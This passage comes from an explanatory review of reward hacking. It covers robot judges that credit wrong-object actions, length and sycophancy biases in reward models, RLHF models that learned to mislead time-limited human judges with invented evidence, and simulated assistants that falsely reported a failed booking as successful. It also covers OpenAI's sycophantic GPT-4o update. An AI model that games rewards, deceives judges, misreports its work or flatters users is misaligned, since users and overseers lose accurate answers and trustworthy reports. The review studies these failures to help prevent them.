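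This check works only if developers know which failure to label and the starting policy produces it at least occasionally. If the 2017 robot had never held its hand in front of the camera before training, the check could not have shown that Robometer or any other judge would reward the trick.

When the check gives a warning, training for fewer rounds does not help much. In the runs from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds and 3.8 points after 40, while success had risen by 1.1 points after 10 rounds and 8.4 points after 40. Stopping at 10 rounds would have avoided most of the added failures but also given up most of the improvement in success.

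### Putting the other objects back

The repair in *CriticHack* removes the credit the robot gets for moving an object the instruction doesn't name. After each attempt, the program restores the simulator's state for each of the eight frames and puts unnamed objects back where they started. It then renders the frames again and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position, but the robot and the middle drawer look as they did during the attempt.

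On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. The overall mean became 0.27, so the check predicted no growth in wrong-object failures. Training on the new frames raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same changes as with the completion reward. In the stacking placement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, decoy stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained in simulation with this reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies.

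The researchers also tried several other repairs:

| Change to the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Render the frames again without moving anything back | Wrong-object failures still grew on both tasks |
| Give no reward if an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm | Drawer successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 |
| Subtract the score under "open the top drawer" | Wrong-object failures ranked above successes |
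| Use a classifier trained on labelled outcomes | Success rose by 15.8 points, with no growth in wrong-object failures |

The first result shows that the repair works because it puts the objects back. The 1 mm rule failed because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes also nudged another drawer, so the rule penalized nearly every good attempt. The classifier worked from the second starting policy, but it needed 384 labelled attempts on the drawer task, while re-rendering needs none.

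Re-rendering needs a simulator that records where every object is, and someone has to decide which objects the instruction names. That is easy for "open the middle drawer" but harder for "tidy the kitchen". Re-rendering could also hide accidents. If a robot knocked over a glass that the instruction didn't mention, the new frames would show the glass upright, so developers would need a separate penalty for such damage.

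### Is this a case of salience?

Robometer rewards motion that looks like the task and gives too little weight to which object moved. Other studies of models that judge robots have found similar errors. In the November benchmark, general-purpose VLMs were much more likely to report lost progress after a robot dropped something than at other times, but barely more likely to report it after a robot put an object in the wrong place. A drop looks like a setback, but a judge has to check a wrong placement against the instruction to tell that it isn't progress.

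Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, describe a robot that had to lift a lid with both hands and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models they tested gave the attempt high rewards. When ranking real robot videos, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for simple pick-and-place tasks, but on only 52% to 62% for tool use. Tian and colleagues attribute the errors to training data with too few real failures.

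The upper drawer is about as easy to see as the middle one, so this failure differs from overlooking a small or hidden event. In *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), VLMs judged success almost perfectly when it depended on visible object motion and with close to chance accuracy when it depended on contact. Opening the wrong drawer involves plenty of visible motion, but the judge also has to compare the drawer that moved with the one in the instruction, and Robometer's scores hardly depend on whether they match.

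The coloured cubes come closest to a direct test of salience. Stacking a near-red decoy is as wrong as stacking a blue one, but the near-red decoy is harder to distinguish from the target. From the same position, near-red decoys scored 0.67 on average and blue ones 0.17. Robometer was apparently much better at penalizing the mistake when the colour made it obvious. These averages come from only 26 and 21 stacks, respectively, and Luo and colleagues didn't use this reward to train separate policies on each colour.

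A more obvious colour difference doesn't help with every reward model, though. The researchers also trained the noise-sequence component against LIV, an older model that scores how well the last image matches the instruction's text. Stacks of the blue decoy grew in all four runs, while stacks of the near-red decoy grew in none. With Robometer, stacks of the near-red decoy grew in two of five runs and stacks of the blue one in none. How easy a colour is to distinguish therefore depends on the reward model.

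The drawer results do show neglect. Among attempts that ended in either a success or a wrong-object failure, the starting policy opened the right drawer 55% of the time. The figure was 52% after Robometer training and 66% after completion training. With Robometer training, the robot got better at opening drawers but not at choosing the right one, although the completion runs show that it could have learned to choose better.

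The re-rendered reward is a closer control than completion because it uses the same model and instruction as the Robometer runs and changes only whether unnamed objects appear to have moved. It also brought the figure to 66%, which is strong evidence that credit for moving the wrong object caused the neglect.

True success still rose under Robometer because pulling a handle is part of the task, and a robot that learns to pull handles will sometimes pull the right one. The policy trained with Robometer is better than the starting policy if opening the wrong drawer only wastes time. But if opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, the changes of 10.2 and 10.9 points roughly cancel out, whereas completion training still produces a net gain of about 12 points.

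## Long, confident and well-formatted answers

A reward model for text can easily detect that an answer is long, sounds confident or follows the requested layout, but it is harder to detect whether the answer is right. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model can predict many of their choices from length alone, and a policy can then raise its score by writing more.

### How much of the gain came from length

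In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in language models with 7 billion parameters. They ran standard RLHF on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions. Stack uses votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange. RLCD contains conversations with pairs of replies, one of which a language model wrote to be better than the other.

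Answers got longer in all three cases. To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word). They then compared average rewards within each bucket:

$$\text{gain at equal length} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\text{ after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{ before}}\right),$$

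where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose 40-token answers score 1 and 100-token answers score 3, both before and after training. A policy that switches from short answers to long ones gains 2 points of reward, but its gain at equal length is zero.

| Preferences | Average tokens | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
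| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the share was still only 15%.

The preference data favoured length only slightly. In WebGPT, annotators preferred the longer answer in 56% of pairs. But the reward model's scores for different answers to the same question had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the model learned little from most training pairs, and that its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, even when those predictions were wrong.

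Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, had mixed results. On Stack, the policy's answers averaged only 148 tokens, and simulated judges preferred them to answers from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy to 53%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length barely changed.

### Useful detail or padding?

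Longer answers often help readers, and the bucket comparison cannot separate useful detail from padding. The whole gain from writing more counts as an effect of length, even if the extra text is informative.

Singhal and colleagues therefore replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

$$r = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. By this measure, the learned reward was hardly more useful than counting tokens.

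The judges were language models and may have favoured length, but that doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers sampled eight WebGPT answers from the starting model and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens, against 118 under the length formula, but won only 48% of the time. Training on the formula without a KL penalty also produced longer answers that won less often. The researchers suggest that repetitive padding would take a model far from its starting behaviour, so the penalty steers it toward more descriptive answers. Some of the extra length was therefore probably useful.

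*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separates substance from length more cleanly, using questions about law, policy and compliance. Lawyers prepared good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to contain a particular flaw. The flawed answers were on average only 1% longer. In some, the language model had removed appropriate caveats. On these pairs, the worst of eight reward models preferred the good answer only 21% of the time, and the next worst 40%. The other six preferred it 57% to 77% of the time. Length cannot explain these failures, which suggest that some reward models overrate confidence.

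The opposite test keeps the answer the same and changes its length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this by adding redundant phrases. A 2026 audit used this approach on mathematics problems, where the correct answer is known.

### An audit of five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four strong recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. For each school mathematics problem, they took a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length. They then had a language model expand the correct solution from an average of 171 words to 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often in either form. These are the shares of pairs in which it did:

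| Reward model | Concise solution | Verbose solution | Verbose solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did well on verbose solutions only because it gives long text higher scores, whereas the four newer models are biased against length. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect. Averaging the four models' scores wouldn't remove the bias, because all four share it. The test may overstate the bias, because a fairly small language model wrote the longer solutions and may have added mistakes that would justify lower scores.

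The correction works inside the reward model, which converts each answer into a long list of numbers $h$ and computes the score from that list. The researchers average $h$ over verbose solutions and over concise ones, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from every answer:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

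After this change, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The audit also measured four other biases:

| Bias | Test | Result | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Add "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points | Left a gap of between −3.6 and 1.8 points |
| Answer order | Move the correct option between positions A and D | Accuracy varied by position, with a standard deviation of 1 to 28 points | Large improvement for DeBERTa, little or none for the others |
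| Sycophancy | Have the user suggest a wrong answer | Models favoured it on 24% to 63% of questions they otherwise got right | Inconsistent, and often reduced helpful agreement |
| Model style | Compare scores with how typical an answer is of a particular language model | Average correlation of about 0.1, and 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models | A single direction is unlikely to capture it |

A reward model's penalty for uncertainty can outweigh its reward for correctness. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hesitant correct answer above a confident wrong one in only 26.5% of pairs. After the correction, this rose to 68.1%.

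The correction works poorly on sycophancy because agreeing with the user is often right. On the same mathematics questions, removing the direction for agreement increased how often AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured users' wrong suggestions, from 76% to 89%. When the model would otherwise have chosen wrongly and the user suggested the right answer, the removal reduced how often it favoured that answer, from 96% to 28%.

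In the audit, using the corrected rewards to choose the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem raised the share of correct choices from 62.1% to 62.8%. Large changes in how a reward model compares specially written pairs may therefore matter much less for the answers a model ordinarily writes. The audit didn't include training policies on the corrected rewards.

### When training increases agreement

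A judge can usually see a user's opinion in the prompt but may have to look up whether it is true. If agreeing with a false belief earns more reward on average than correcting the user, weak optimization makes agreement more common. Shapira and colleagues also trace this difference in reward to the raters' choices.

For a prompt that states a false belief, take every pair of an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$. Let $P$ be the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$, and average the log-odds over all the pairs:

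$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P}{1-P}\right].$$

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, the reward model gives agreement a higher average reward than correction exactly when $B$ is positive. The answer with the higher average reward may not be the one raters prefer in most pairs. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. The log-odds are about 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so their average, $B$, is about −0.09. Correction therefore gets a slightly higher average reward, although raters usually prefer agreement.

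Strong optimization would still increase agreement, because the nine ordinary agreeing answers all score above the correction.

The researchers measured how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

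To test whether this predicts behaviour, they then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement with the user's mistake more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less common on the others. They had sorted the prompts using a different model's answers, so the prediction doesn't depend on one model's wording. An average over all prompts could hide the increase.

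Their proposed repair subtracts a penalty from agreeing answers when the user is wrong. With $\beta$ as the strength of the KL penalty, the smallest sufficient amount is

$$\beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agree}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{correct}]},$$

or zero if this is negative. For example, if every agreeing answer scored 2 and every correction 1, the penalty would be 1. It keeps agreement at the starting model's rate, so it prevents an increase without removing existing sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but didn't train a model with it. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

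### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

Even a correction that works on a reward model may have side effects in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a paper that shares several authors with the audit, explain how this happens. Developers first estimate how much the reward depends on each feature of an answer, using a fixed set of stored answers:

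$$\tilde r = g_1\phi_1 + g_2\phi_2 + \dots + \text{remainder}.$$

If $\phi_1$ is length, subtracting $g_1\phi_1$ from the reward makes the weight on length exactly zero on the stored answers and leaves the other weights unchanged, so a test on those answers will always show that the correction worked. Reinforcement learning then produces new answers. How their features change depends on the remaining weights and on which features tend to occur together in the model's own writing.

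For example, measure length and unjustified confidence in standard deviations from the starting model's averages. The original reward gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confidence, and the correction removes the reward for length. In reality, a unit of length costs readers 0.2 points and a unit of unjustified confidence costs them 1. Assume both features are normally distributed, with correlation $\rho$ in the starting model's answers, and set $\beta$ to 1. The best policy then changes the averages by

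$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = g_{\text{length}} + \rho\, g_{\text{conf}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{conf}} = g_{\text{conf}} + \rho\, g_{\text{length}}.$$

Here are the averages after training on the original reward and on the corrected one:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Length | Confidence | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 → 0.25 | 1.00 → 0.50 | −1.25 → −0.55 |
| 0 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | −0.70 → −0.50 |
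| −0.5 | 0.75 → −0.25 | 0.00 → 0.50 | −0.15 → −0.45 |

In the last row, longer answers contain more hedging, so the reward for length also encourages hedging, which cancels out the reward for confidence. Removing the reward for length makes answers shorter but more overconfident, and their true value falls. A test on stored answers would give the same result for all three rows, because only the starting model differs between them.

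Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models and keep the reward, correction and stored answers the same. The correction succeeds cleanly with the first model. With the second, true value rises but another bias shifts. With the third, another bias shifts and true value doesn't rise. With the fourth, true value falls without any such shift. No measurement on the stored answers can distinguish these outcomes, even if it includes each answer's true value.

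The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. Under a second theorem, developers can identify the outcome by comparing answers from policies trained with and without the correction. This result follows almost directly from the paper's definitions of the outcomes. In practice, developers would need a good measure of true value and a list of the biases that might shift.

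The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, with and without a length penalty, and ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

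Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have approved the penalty. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, which is strong evidence that the penalty caused the changes. Whether optimization pressure shifted from length to confidence and thereby reduced accuracy is less clear. Confidence rose only slightly, and shorter answers may be less accurate for other reasons. The audit also found that this reward model already undervalued verbose solutions in mathematics, so the penalty may have worsened an existing bias against length.

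The researchers also retested a published correction that adjusts scores for length. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison, all four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers to general requests higher after the correction. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before. With one reward model, the correction made choosing the highest-scoring mathematics solution 3.6 points less accurate.

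A penalty on length could also favour sycophantic answers. When eight language models responded to Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong according to other users, the responses that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Developers who shorten answers should therefore measure sycophancy and confidence in the new policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution.

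### A reward for format alone

Neglect can also occur when the reward measures exactly what its designer specified. In a small experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model was given school mathematics problems and had to put its final answer between two tags. The reward checked only for the tags. Over 100 training steps, the share of answers in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps.

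This is clear neglect of accuracy, but a learned bias didn't cause it. The reward was a fixed rule, with no judge for formatting to impress, and the experimenter had deliberately left accuracy out. The result shows how far performance on an omitted goal can fall, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would suggest, but it doesn't show that reward models overvalue format.

The experiment used one small model and one random seed, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models. In a comparison run, accuracy made up 70% of the reward and format 30%. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and format compliance from 0.390 to 0.838, so the model could learn the format without getting worse at mathematics.

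## Language models that persuade time-limited judges

A policy that fools a reward model may not fool people. If it pads its answers until they are hard to read, developers will probably notice after looking at a few. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for a more serious problem, in which training makes wrong answers more convincing to the people who check them. They found it in all three setups, but in 2026 three other researchers examined the study's code and argued that faults in it probably caused much of the effect.

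### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset. For each question about a passage, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The programming task used algorithmic problems from the APPS dataset, and the model had to write a Python program for each. The researchers could check the model's reading answers against those that people had already settled on without time limits. They could check its programs against an average of 34 tests per problem, all of which a correct program had to pass.

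The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on three rewards. For reading, they used a task-specific reward model trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used a fixed rule. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the rule gave a program 1 point if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The rule's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

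The final judges were human. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage available. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The judges earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and none saw the same question twice.

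### Approval without correctness

| Reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, and Wen and colleagues found that it fell by 1.8 points under the general reward. The false positive rate in the last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its rise can't come from a change in which problems the model failed.

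Under the general reward, approval rose by 11.2 points relative to correctness, and the judges' mistakes rose by 7.4 points in total. Every mistake is either a wrong answer approved or a right answer rejected, so wrongly approved answers must have increased by 9.3 points and wrongly rejected ones decreased by 1.9. If correctness stayed level under the task-specific reward, the same calculation gives increases of 10.8 points in wrongly approved answers and 4.8 in wrongly rejected ones. In that setup, judges probably also became worse at recognising right answers, which persuasion alone would not explain.

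The judges put at least as much effort into checking answers produced after training. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after training, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

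As a control, Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for correctness itself. Correctness rose, and false positives increased much less than under the three rewards above. On the reading task, however, the control reward didn't depend on the argument, so training did nothing to improve it, and weak arguments often left the judges unsure. The control therefore can't show whether training with a reward model that could identify right answers would also have made wrong ones more convincing.

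### How the answers changed

Before training, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot. The model cited irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it defended one answer throughout and invented more plausible evidence for it. In an answer about funding for open-access journals, it made up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. Other arguments quoted real text selectively or contained causal fallacies that the judges missed.

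The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, although the model had never seen those tests, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure let the judge find the mistake.

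The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on testing. These programs also contained fewer of the errors that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The model got better at passing a few simple tests, which is a conspicuous sign of success, without getting better at the task.

An existing detection method that reads a model's internal activations did little better than chance at identifying flawed programs from the RLHF-trained model. The same method had identified flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model with an AUROC of 0.993.

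### What the models could not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the reading experiment with the general reward. They first reproduced its automatic part and found, as in the original, that the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Even the published starting model chose B 88.5% of the time. They looked for a cause in the code and found two faults.

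The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could assess whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether the story supported it. This is an extreme case of the partly observed work in Lang and colleagues' theorem.

The code also cut the story that the policy received to roughly its first 480 tokens. The critics used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. If the policy answered all the answerable questions correctly and guessed on the others, it would be right about 56% or 57% of the time. The original policy started at about 52%, so it had little room to improve unless the wording of the questions and answers gave extra clues.

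Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't mention either limitation. Its appendix omits the story from the list of the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so readers could hardly have learned of the problem from this list.

### One repair and one ablation

The critics then trained a repaired version. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. This required replacing Llama 2, which can read at most 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, and they rewrote the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. (A training curve in their appendix starts at 36% and ends at 70%. The low start may reflect responses that contained no readable answer.)

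Because so much had changed, they also ran an ablation, which undoes one change to measure its effect. They kept the new model and prompts but removed the story from the reward model's input and shortened the policy's copy again.

| Run | Story | Model and prompts | Accuracy | Reward up, accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Cut or missing | Original | About 52% → 50% | Yes |
| Ablation | Cut or missing | New | Close to chance | No |
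| Full repair | Complete | New | 49% → 72% | No |

The ablation and the full repair differ only in access to the story, so that access explains most of the gain in accuracy. Reward hacking had already disappeared in the ablation, without the story, so something about the new model or prompts must have removed it. The critics didn't test these separately. In their summary, they attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing information, which their ablation contradicts.

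The new prompts offer one possible explanation. They describe a check that marks which quotations appear in the story, and they tell the reward model to distrust the others. Invented evidence might then lose reward even if the reward model cannot read the story.

The critics also define reward hacking narrowly, as reward rising while accuracy falls. This definition excludes cases where accuracy stays at chance while the arguments become more convincing, which is almost what the original study reported. Its accuracy fell by only about two points, and its main evidence came from human judges. The critics ran no new human study, so nobody knows whether judges would have found the wrong answers in the ablation or the repaired run more convincing.

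Even if wrong answers in the repaired run had become as convincing as in the original experiment, where judges' approval of them rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, the repair would have reduced the harm. Wrong answers fell from 51% of the total to 28% in the repaired run, so the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would have dropped from about 24% to 20%. In the original run, about half the answers were wrong throughout, so the same increase in approval would take that share from about 22% to 35%.

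The critics reran only one of the three setups. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, since it never saw the story either. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code that judges found hard to read. The critics didn't retrain a programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The programming result still stands, although its reward was a rule the researchers wrote, not a learned reward model.

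### The original team's reply

The original researchers stand by their claim, replying that they built flaws into the rewards on purpose to imitate poor supervision, but never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive people. In their view, a hackable reward doesn't make the deception intentional, because fooling a reward model is very different from fooling a person. They withheld the story because people with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer, and earlier debate experiments had also given judges less information than debaters. They added that popular training software often shortens long inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this.

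The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. The judges in the final study had the passage for three minutes, so they could look up a quotation, and Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the earlier debate experiments had aids such as a tool for verifying quotations. Judges' lack of time also doesn't justify hiding the story from the policy. The original paper presented its setup as standard practice, in contrast to studies that use brittle rewards designed for hacking, but its reading experiment resembles those studies because the reward model can't see the story. Even with the passage, though, the judges approved more wrong answers after training.

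### Persuasion when the truth is available

The two faults encourage persuasion in different ways. A policy that cannot find the right answer can raise its score only by arguing better. If the reward model can't recognise the right answer, being correct doesn't raise the score, even when the policy can produce that answer. The reading experiment had both faults, so it can't show whether either is necessary. In the programming task, a fully correct program received the same reward as one that passed only two easy tests.

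Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case in which the policy sometimes knew the truth. An assistant in a simulated shop advised users who could see only the prices. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information listed a feature that the user wanted as present, absent or unspecified. They then counted how often it claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction:

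| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

RLHF multiplied the odds of a false claim by about 21 when the information was missing and by about 16 when the assistant had information showing that the feature was absent. Missing information therefore strengthened the effect but wasn't necessary for it. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. The model could still answer with an honest "no", but that earned little reward because training rewarded immediate satisfaction.

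Policies can exploit even a judge that sees the whole solution and usually rewards right answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. The policy's accuracy rose from slightly below 67% to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while its reward kept rising. Training on verified answers reached 77.3%, so the policy still had room to improve.

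Reward hacking developed here even though the policy could give correct answers and was rewarded for them. The policy got better at mathematics before it got worse, which suggests that a fairly good judge delays hacking but does not prevent it. The repaired reading run might also have declined with more training or a weaker reward model.

Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more training steps. Some of this stability may have come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch writing solutions. The critic could also exploit the judge. When the researchers set no word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, so they capped critiques at 150 words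 or fewer.

A policy can exploit a judge without rhetoric. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that language-model judges were easy to exploit even on school mathematics. The outputs that exploited them were ordinary wrong solutions, so training can raise the reward just by favouring errors that the judge misses.

These results make it unlikely that policies turn to persuasion only when they can't answer correctly. It seems to matter more whether honest work gets a higher reward than a convincing error. Which one gets the higher reward can change during training, as further improvement gets harder, and also depends on who gives the feedback.

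### Training on user feedback

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in production systems, but attribute those cases to user feedback, which they consider importantly different from feedback from paid annotators.

One of the critics, Micah Carroll, had earlier co-written *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024), which describes models trained on approval from simulated users. In one task, a user asked an assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the assistant could see and the user couldn't. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, which lowered its reward. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, a false report much like those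 that some coding agents make, or to talk the user out of the trip.

The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to discourage bookings instead, which is harder to detect.

User feedback also lets a policy adapt to the person who will judge it. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and encouraged them, while it gave the other users appropriate advice. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many annotators share. Williams and colleagues therefore expected annotators to be harder to game than users, but they cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as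 evidence that annotators can still be gamed. Carroll's later critique weakens that evidence. The simulated users were language models, so the results show what training on such feedback can produce, but not how often real users give it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released in April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

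Before the release, some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users in a trial liked it. The trial measured users' approval, which the new reward had also trained the model to win. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

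## Medical and science answers graded by checklist

Developers can try to stop a judge from rewarding answers that only look impressive by giving it a checklist. Many questions in medicine and science have no single correct answer that a program could check, so someone writes a list of criteria for each question, called a rubric. A language model called the verifier then decides which criteria an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found two ways for a policy to exploit such a reward. The verifier may credit content that isn't in the answer, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

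### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The verifier sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and to 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

An answer thus earns the weight of every desirable criterion it meets and every undesirable one it avoids, as a share of the total.

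Suppose someone asks how to treat a sprained ankle. A short answer correctly recommends rest and ice. A long one adds more advice but wrongly suggests a hot bath on the first day.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends rest and ice | 4 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs of a fracture | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the pain continues | 2 | Not met | Met |
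| Contains no false medical statements | 1 | Met | Not met |
| **Reward** | | **0.5** | **0.9** |

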